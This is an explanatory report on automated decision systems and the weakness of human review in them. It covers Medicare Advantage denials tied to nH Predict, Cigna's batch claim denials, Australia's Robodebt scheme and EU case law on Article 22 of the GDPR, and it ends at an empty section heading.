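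An agency could test whether its screeners notice wrong scores by including closed cases with altered scores in their training, some too high and some too low, and counting how many the screeners catch. Doing this with open cases would be unethical because it could put children at risk. People may behave differently when no child is at risk, but the agency would at least learn whether its newer screeners can still assess a family's records without the tool.

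## Insurance denials and the reviewing doctor

Unlike Allegheny County's hotline staff, who weren't paid more for investigating fewer families, health insurers earn more when they pay for less care. Many American insurers now use software to help decide what to pay for. Much of the evidence about this comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the coverage.

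### Why a shorter stay saves the insurer money

The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when a member's care costs less. Suppose a woman of 80 leaves the hospital after breaking her hip and could either move to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists treat her every day, or go home and have them visit. Under traditional Medicare in 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650, and 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Private insurers negotiate their own prices, but they probably save a similar amount by choosing home care. If they pay the facility by the day, they also save whenever a patient leaves earlier.

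Some of these savings may harm nobody. The same report cites studies, mostly using data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital but did at least as well as other patients. Insurers also have a reason not to send people home too soon, because they have to pay if patients return to hospital. But they don't pay when a daughter gives up work to look after her mother, or when a family pays for extra weeks of care itself.

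### From forecast to denial

UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, manages this kind of care through naviHealth, which its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will stay in the facility, how far she will recover and what help she will need at home. The comparison draws on about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers.

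UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes how people and software divide the work. Before a patient enters a facility, the insurer must agree to pay, a step called prior authorization. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, reviews the request, and a coordinator reviews the stay at intervals after the patient moves in. Coordinators can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't establish that a patient qualifies, they refer the case to a medical director, a doctor who makes the decision. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. If the doctor ends coverage, the patient receives a notice and can appeal.

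On paper, this arrangement is strict because a doctor has to review every denial. The doctor also has to apply a legal test, which includes whether the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only a facility can provide. A forecast based on when similar patients went home doesn't show whether the patient needs that care. If insurers cut some of those earlier stays short, the forecast may also be too short for people who need the usual care.

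UnitedHealth Group says that its medical directors don't rely on nH Predict when they deny care, but that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay. The tool's forecast can therefore influence when a patient loses coverage even if the doctor never looks at it.

A document from 2019 shows how hard it is to separate these two effects. nH Predict appears to have estimated that one patient would need 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer told the Senate that naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day. naviHealth may simply have followed the forecast, or a coordinator may have used it to schedule a review at which a doctor independently found that the patient no longer qualified. Records of many patients could help settle this. If the doctors judge independently, they should often find that a patient still needs care on the forecast date and approve more days.

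### What the records show about UnitedHealthcare

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth Group, alleging that the company had used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care.

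Nobody has proved that allegation. The Senate investigators did obtain UnitedHealthcare's own figures on how often it initially denied requests for prior authorization:

| Type of care | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. The investigators found no sign that members had become healthier, and Medicare's criteria had changed little, apart from being relaxed temporarily during the pandemic. The company's practices are therefore the most likely cause, but the figures don't show whether nH Predict was responsible.

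Some evidence suggests that high denial rates have causes other than the software. UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer more intensive therapy, in June 2024. Sixteen smaller insurers denied 41% on average, according to a July 2026 letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). But UnitedHealth Group has offered sworn evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for those facilities, and the plaintiffs have offered no evidence that it does. Humana, another large insurer, raised its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The increase followed training sessions for its reviewers, which suggests that insurers can increase denials by instructing people as well as by installing software.

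UnitedHealthcare's internal documents suggest, but do not clearly show, that nH Predict played a part in admission decisions. Notes to a 2022 presentation described coordinators using the tool to determine the "optimal" placement for patients still in hospital. The company told the investigators that the document was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. UnitedHealth Group says in its court filing that coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it in some way before then.

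Minutes from 2021 describe tests of a different model, which sorted requests into those the system could approve and those people had to review. Reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the minutes, denials increased because of evidence against coverage that the original reviewers had missed. This may be true, but a fair test would also have counted the evidence in patients' favour that reviewers missed.

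A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*) that the Senate report mischaracterised the company's practices and ignored federal demands for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. The spokesperson also said that Medicare Advantage members have over 40% fewer avoidable hospitalisations than people in traditional Medicare. That figure covers members in general, most of whom never ask for a nursing facility, so it is little help in judging whether the denials were right.

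### Staff who were expected to match the forecast

The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had pressed its coordinators to follow the algorithm. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents set a target for that year of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

For the patient with a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. No coordinator could be that exact with every patient, so the target presumably applied to an average. A coordinator who let one woman stay four extra days would then have needed other patients to leave early to compensate.

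Coordinators could override the forecast by approving more days, without anyone's permission. If the reports are accurate, they had the authority and information to do so but could be penalized for it. A coordinator can protect herself by referring the patient to a medical director instead. Even if the doctor judges each case independently, more stays may end than before, because some patients whom a coordinator would have approved now go to a doctor who may deny them.

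This also weakens UnitedHealth Group's main defence, that only doctors deny care, because the coordinators decide which patients the doctors consider. It would be useful to know what share of referred stays medical directors approve, and whether it changed after naviHealth introduced the target.

### Where the Lokken case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealthcare breached its contract and its duty to act in good faith. The company states in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make claim decisions, so the court will consider whether the company kept that promise rather than whether each patient deserved more care.

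The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth Group must hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its makers hoped to gain and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also disclose evaluation, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on post-acute care. Those records could show whether staff were penalized for overriding the forecast. The company does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data.

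The plaintiffs claim that members paid too much for plans that didn't deliver the promised review by doctors. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the request came far too late. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

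### Why reversed appeals don't give the error rate

News stories about the case often mention an AI "with a 90% error rate". The figure comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both numbers are right, they give almost no information about the 99.8% who didn't appeal.

Better figures exist for requests to enter a skilled nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. Their denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for long-term care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF,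 reports that the insurers denied 12% of requests overall. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *v* the share of appeals that succeed. Assume for now that every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one didn't. The share of all denials that were wrong must then be at least *av*, which assumes that every denial nobody appealed was right. It can be at most

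1 − *a*(1 − *v*),

which assumes that every one of them was wrong. With the OIG's figures, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 99%. With the plaintiffs' figures, it could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%.

The denials people appeal may not be representative. Families probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate across all denials. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, or have no relative to do it for them.

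A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, because the patient's doctor may have sent new information. KFF points out that insurers have another reason to give way. If they refuse an appeal, it goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's government quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it cheaper to concede nearly all of them. An insurer that does so, as UnitedHealthcare did when it reversed 99.7%, is in practice denying care mainly to people who don't appeal.

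To estimate the error rate, someone has to examine denials whether or not anyone appealed them. The OIG did this in an earlier study of a sample of 2019 denials for many kinds of care. It found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's rules. That is much lower than 90%, but it still implied nearly 85,000 wrongly denied requests that year. Since the minimum for skilled nursing facilities is 17%, either denials there are wrong more often than average or some of the reversals were concessions.

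The 2024 figures can't give an error rate for nH Predict either. HEALTH CARE un-covered notes that insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials for requests that naviHealth processed, and treats these denials as tied to an algorithm. But they were denials of admission to a facility, and UnitedHealth Group says coordinators had stopped using the tool for admissions a year earlier. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for admissions, 12.9%, was also close to the average for the 19 insurers. Lokken's dispute was about how long he could stay, not whether he could be admitted.

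Appeals are a poor override for this kind of decision, no matter how many denials were wrong. If half were wrong, appeals corrected only about a third of the mistakes. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. A patient waiting in a hospital bed can lose strength that a successful appeal won't restore. In late 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use these predictions to correct bad denials before sending them, or to identify patients it could deny because they were unlikely to appeal successfully.

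### Cigna's one-second reviews

Another large insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for the procedure, the system marks the claim for denial and a doctor signs the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

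Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool without artificial intelligence, which it applies to low-cost tests and procedures. It also stressed that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. That distinguishes PxDx from nH Predict, because an unpaid bill is easier to put right than a missed month of rehabilitation, but it doesn't address the complaint that the doctor's review was a formality. A doctor who spends a second on a claim can't find a reason to override the denial, so the catch rate and the false-alarm rate must both be close to zero, and the decisions are about as good as Cigna's list.

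If the list is accurate, Cigna could argue that reading every file would waste doctors' time, and the break-even condition would support that argument. But then Cigna should say that a rule makes the decision, so that patients know what to challenge. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the plaintiffs in the lawsuit have asked a federal court in California to let them represent three million members.

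### Rules that require an individual decision

Under federal rules that took effect in 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including her history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. It can refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if she doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explained that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but can't end coverage because of the prediction alone. They have to reassess the patient first.

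These rules improve the information that the reviewer has to consider, but they don't give her more time with each file or stop her employer from rewarding her for short stays. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, so there was no sign of an early fall. This is only weak evidence against the rules, because they had been in force for less than six months and the figures don't cover decisions to end a stay.

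California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, takes a similar approach. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own clinical record and can't rely only on data about groups. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional can deny care as medically unnecessary. UnitedHealth Group says it already follows a stricter version of that last requirement, so the requirement would change little at naviHealth. The act also does little for people in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans, just as it overrode most of the Lokken claims.

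Other states have since tried to give the doctor a more substantial role. In 2025, Texas barred insurers from using an automated system to make a denial, even in part. The same year, Arizona passed a law requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Arizona's wording seems to rule out signing denials in batches, but a doctor could still open each file for ten seconds and call it an individual review unless the regulator checks how long reviews take and how often doctors disagree with the recommendation.

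The Senate report recommended rules to keep predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers. It also recommended that CMS collect denial figures for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump. The rise at UnitedHealthcare didn't show up in its total denial rate, which barely moved. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detailed data and expects to require it from 2027. Audits could change an insurer's incentives more than another rule about who signs the denial letter, since they would make wrong denials costly even when patients don't appeal.

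### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for care without requiring prior approval. In January 2026, CMS began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, some nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Only a clinician with the right licence can refuse a request. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, or skip prior approval and have the claim reviewed before payment.

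These safeguards protect patients in some ways that Medicare Advantage doesn't. The trial excludes emergencies, and unlimited resubmission lets a doctor supply a missing fact without starting a formal appeal. But CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality measures. A company therefore earns money when its clinicians refuse care, much as an insurer does, and the clinicians may feel the same pressure as naviHealth's coordinators.

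A high refusal rate in the trial wouldn't prove that this has happened, because a programme that reviews only doubtful services should refuse more of them. In the few areas where traditional Medicare already required approval, it denied 22.9% of requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. That is about three times the overall rate in Medicare Advantage.

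CMS could have independent doctors review a random sample of the decisions, including refusals that nobody challenged, and make companies repay what they earned from the wrong ones. The sample would also have to include approvals. Otherwise a company could avoid repayment by approving doubtful requests, and Medicare would keep paying for the useless operations that the trial is meant to prevent.

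## Robodebt: a government removes the human check

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people through a process it had designed to need as few officials as possible. It claimed that they had under-reported their earnings while on welfare benefits, but it had estimated those earnings with a method that was often wrong and had no proper legal basis. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, reprints the overview of the commission's report.

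### The check that officials used to make

Australian income support falls as a recipient earns more, and the law counts earnings fortnight by fortnight. Recipients told the Department of Human Services what they had earned in each fortnight. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker, but didn't have to say when in the tax year they had paid it.

The department had compared these two sets of records for years before Robodebt. Staff picked out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records before the department decided whether to claim a debt.

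In early 2015, the department proposed to review 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, which would have taken its staff 43 years at the old pace. The proposal therefore removed the officer's inquiries and relied on the tax office's figures unless the recipient disproved them. It was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. But a discrepancy isn't necessarily an overpayment. Staff had also already reviewed the most promising files for those years, and the Royal Commission concluded that they had probably recovered most of the money.

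### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a café from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. The café then closes, and she finds no work from January to June. During those months she receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. In this simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

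The tax office has a record of A$26,000, while the department has a record of no earnings at all, because she had no reason to report her wages before she claimed. The system divides the A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year:

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the system assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
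| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | She made no claim | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the alleged overpayment comes to A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The department often added a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$6,435. Averaging also understates her earnings from July to December, but that error doesn't help her because she wasn't claiming then.

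The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation that it is especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The result could also depend on the employment dates an employer gave. If the café had given the exact dates of her job, the system would have spread her wages over only those months and found no debt.

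Answering the department's letter honestly could make things worse. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount earned, and both would be correct in her case. The department didn't warn people that it would then average the amount they had confirmed.

### From the official to the citizen

Robodebt left it to the recipient to override the calculation. She had to show when she had earned the money, up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. An officer could have used legal powers to make the café's owner produce the records, but the recipient could only ask him for them, and only if she could find him.

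Many people didn't know they had to respond. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, which were often years old, or to online accounts that people no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people towards the website. The debt notices also didn't explain the calculation. By late January 2017, the department had used averaged earnings to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

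An officer who did speak to a recipient might not have been able to help. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes a January 2017 warning from a staff member, who said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the recipient or employer had already supplied. Staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, could look up the records their tool had missed. The government publicly dismissed the staff member's claims as incorrect, but the department introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as confirming some of the staff's concerns.

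Recipients had little time to correct a mistake before it cost them money. If people still on benefits didn't arrange repayment within 28 days of the debt notice, the department began automatic deductions. The department could also take former recipients' tax refunds or savings, and it issued most of the notices for this automatically.

A recipient could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but she had to understand the debt well enough to challenge it. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, said in a University of Sydney interview (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. Tribunal members set aside some debts because averaging alone couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging in others. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily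 learn that the argument had worked.

### What officials knew

Officials knew about the scheme's legal problem before it began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

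In 2017, after newspapers reported many wrong debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Officials gave him a new in-house opinion that supported averaging without citing any statute or case. When he pressed them for earlier advice, they produced the 2014 warning and falsely claimed that the department had since changed the scheme to deal with it. He concluded that the system calculated accurate debts from the available information, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

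An outside law firm advised in a 2018 draft that averaging was unlawful, but officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it. When a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. In November, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and settled a second recipient's case, Amato, with a court declaration to the same effect as the Solicitor-General's advice.

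The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading officers of the other department in 2015 and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It didn't refer either for prosecution, because it had too little admissible evidence. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

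Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the investigation also cleared him of misleading Cabinet and confirmed that averaging was a longstanding practice. Staff had used averaging before 2015, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the average matched her real earnings, which gave them evidence that Robodebt lacked.

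### The harm and the repayments

The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) gave these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and also referred to many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. The department sometimes reviewed the individual case after such a death, but not the scheme.

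In 2020, the government promised to refund the debts it had collected through averaging and cancel those still unpaid. It paid a further A$112 million under a class-action settlement that the court approved in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen. Two recipients tried to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In 2025, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

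Under the new settlement, people who repaid money they didn't owe can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who repaid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they repaid, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. People in either group can instead seek a larger sum by documenting the harm in detail.

Even this compensation requires the affected person to act. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, at most 29% of the 433,000. One person who objected to the settlement argued that many vulnerable people wouldn't realise they had to register, because the first settlement hadn't required it. Requiring evidence is more reasonable here than in Robodebt, because these people are claiming additional losses that the government can't look up. But the government knew whose money it had taken, so it could have paid them the fixed amount without waiting for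 them to register.

The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money the government had no right to claim. Eureka Street gives a better measure of the scheme's failure, reporting that by the time of the Royal Commission's report it had cost the government A$565.2 million instead of saving A$1.7 billion. This was partly because the website worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

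### Was the algorithm to blame?

Robodebt's central calculation was a division that a clerk could do on paper. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that the problem was people's failure to understand the machine's limits, not a failure of the machine. The history largely supports her. In 2015, department staff ran a manual version of the scheme, which also relied on the tax office's figures when a recipient didn't respond. The staff didn't prevent the error, because their instructions required them to make it. People also wrote the misleading Cabinet proposal and deceived the Ombudsman.

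But the scale of the harm depended on automation. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission describing the system as "extremely rigid", because it could only follow its coded rules until someone changed them. Under the old process, an officer who called the café's owner would have learned that the job ended in December.

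Making averaging lawful wouldn't have been enough either. If Parliament had authorised it, the café worker would have legally owed A$6,435 for benefits she had needed and correctly claimed.

The 2015 pilot had already indicated that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. If at least 60% of the debts were wrong, the break-even condition requires a catch rate only two-thirds as high as the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who cancelled debts at random would have met it. This calculation is crude, because some people owed a smaller amount and cancelling their whole debt would not have been fully correct. Still, an officer with the authority to reject an averaged figure would not have needed much skill to improve the results.

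### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations. The Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit the systems. Agencies would have to give people a clear way to seek review, explain in plain language how their systems work, and make the rules available to independent experts. The Commission also recommended that staff generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions. Publishing them could help one person's successful appeal protect others with the same problem.

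The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It has since implemented those on preparing budget proposals and cooperating with the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

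Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. The government finished consulting on a framework in January 2025 but has not said when it will publish a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report. Recipients may also not know that a computer made a decision about them. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the information commissioner examined 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

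Meanwhile, the government has removed another human override. Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much support older people qualify for, using information that human assessors collect. The assessors can't override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people whose health had worsened received a lower classification. When the article was published in July 2026, the Senate had passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgment, but the lower house had not.

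According to iTnews, a separate bill on disability support would let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgment. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported in August that the bill had passed a parliamentary vote. In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would generally prohibit automating such judgments and require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions, according to a summary by OPAX, a website that tracks parliament (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

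Chaney's bill would also guarantee a right to request a review, which would help people who receive a notice and realise that it is wrong. To protect people who never see the notice, the law would also have to stop an agency from treating silence as proof of a debt, and require an official to confirm the amount before the agency collects it.

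## The right to human intervention in European law

Kate Chaney's bill would give Australians a right that people in the European Union already have. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone and let the people affected ask for a human to intervene. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. It requires that somebody be able to override them even if nobody complains, but that requirement doesn't apply yet.

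### Which decisions Article 22 covers

Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Although the article is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it prohibits such decisions in principle, and that the person does not have to invoke it.

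The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same three rights. A European version of Robodebt would probably have needed such a law, since welfare recipients had no contract with the department and hadn't consented. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

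A bank that automatically refuses the woman who wants a car loan will probably rely on the contract exception. She can ask for a review only after the refusal. If a loan officer decides, using the score as advice, Article 22 doesn't apply to the bank's decision, so it gives her no right to a review. A bank could try to avoid the article by adding an officer who approves whatever the system recommends, or by buying the score from another company and claiming that neither of them made an automated decision.

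### When a credit score is itself the decision

The CJEU dealt with the second tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

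The court had to determine whether calculating the score was a decision, whether SCHUFA had made it solely by automated means, and whether it affected the woman significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. To assess the effect on the woman, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

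The main argument for treating the score itself as a decision is that if only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Verfassungsblog (2023) rightly notes that a score is less obviously a decision than a refusal of credit is. The court's conclusion depends heavily on how banks behave, which SCHUFA doesn't control.

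The judgment also doesn't specify how often lenders must follow a score before it counts as a decision. A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that lenders are deferring to the score, because careful lenders would also usually agree with an accurate one. The same ambiguity arose with the Spanish police who used VioGén. A more informative test is how a bank responds when applicants present facts that the score lacks. If it still refuses nearly all of them, the score is effectively the decision.

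Treating SCHUFA as the decision-maker also complicates the remedy. A SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry, but only the bank can grant the loan, so a borrower may need someone to intervene at both.

### The explanation an applicant can demand

A person needs to know how an organisation reached a decision to contest it well. Article 22 doesn't list a right to an explanation, but the GDPR separately gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, which began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

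According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't learn much from it. The court suggested telling the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

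This kind of explanation would help the applicant whose monthly income of 3,400 euros the bank's system misread as 340. If the bank told her that it would have approved the loan at an income of 1,500 euros, she would know that it had the wrong figure. It is less useful if the data are correct but the rule is unreasonable. She would learn that three missed payments had counted against her, but she would still have to persuade someone that her stay in hospital should excuse them.

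Companies can't refuse an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. This protects customers, but a dispute over secrecy could easily take longer than a customer would wait for a phone contract.

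### When human involvement counts

Regulators have had to define real human involvement to prevent organisations from avoiding Article 22 by using a token reviewer. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Under a literal reading, one click by an employee would be enough to avoid the article.

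Europe's data protection authorities had already rejected that reading in joint guidelines revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. The authorities also ask organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

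The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic.

An insurer's doctor who signs denials in batches without opening the files would fail the test. The test is harder to apply to a reviewer who opens every file but nearly always agrees with the system. Regulators could look at how long she spends on each case and what happened to colleagues who disagreed.

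### Attempts to relax the rule

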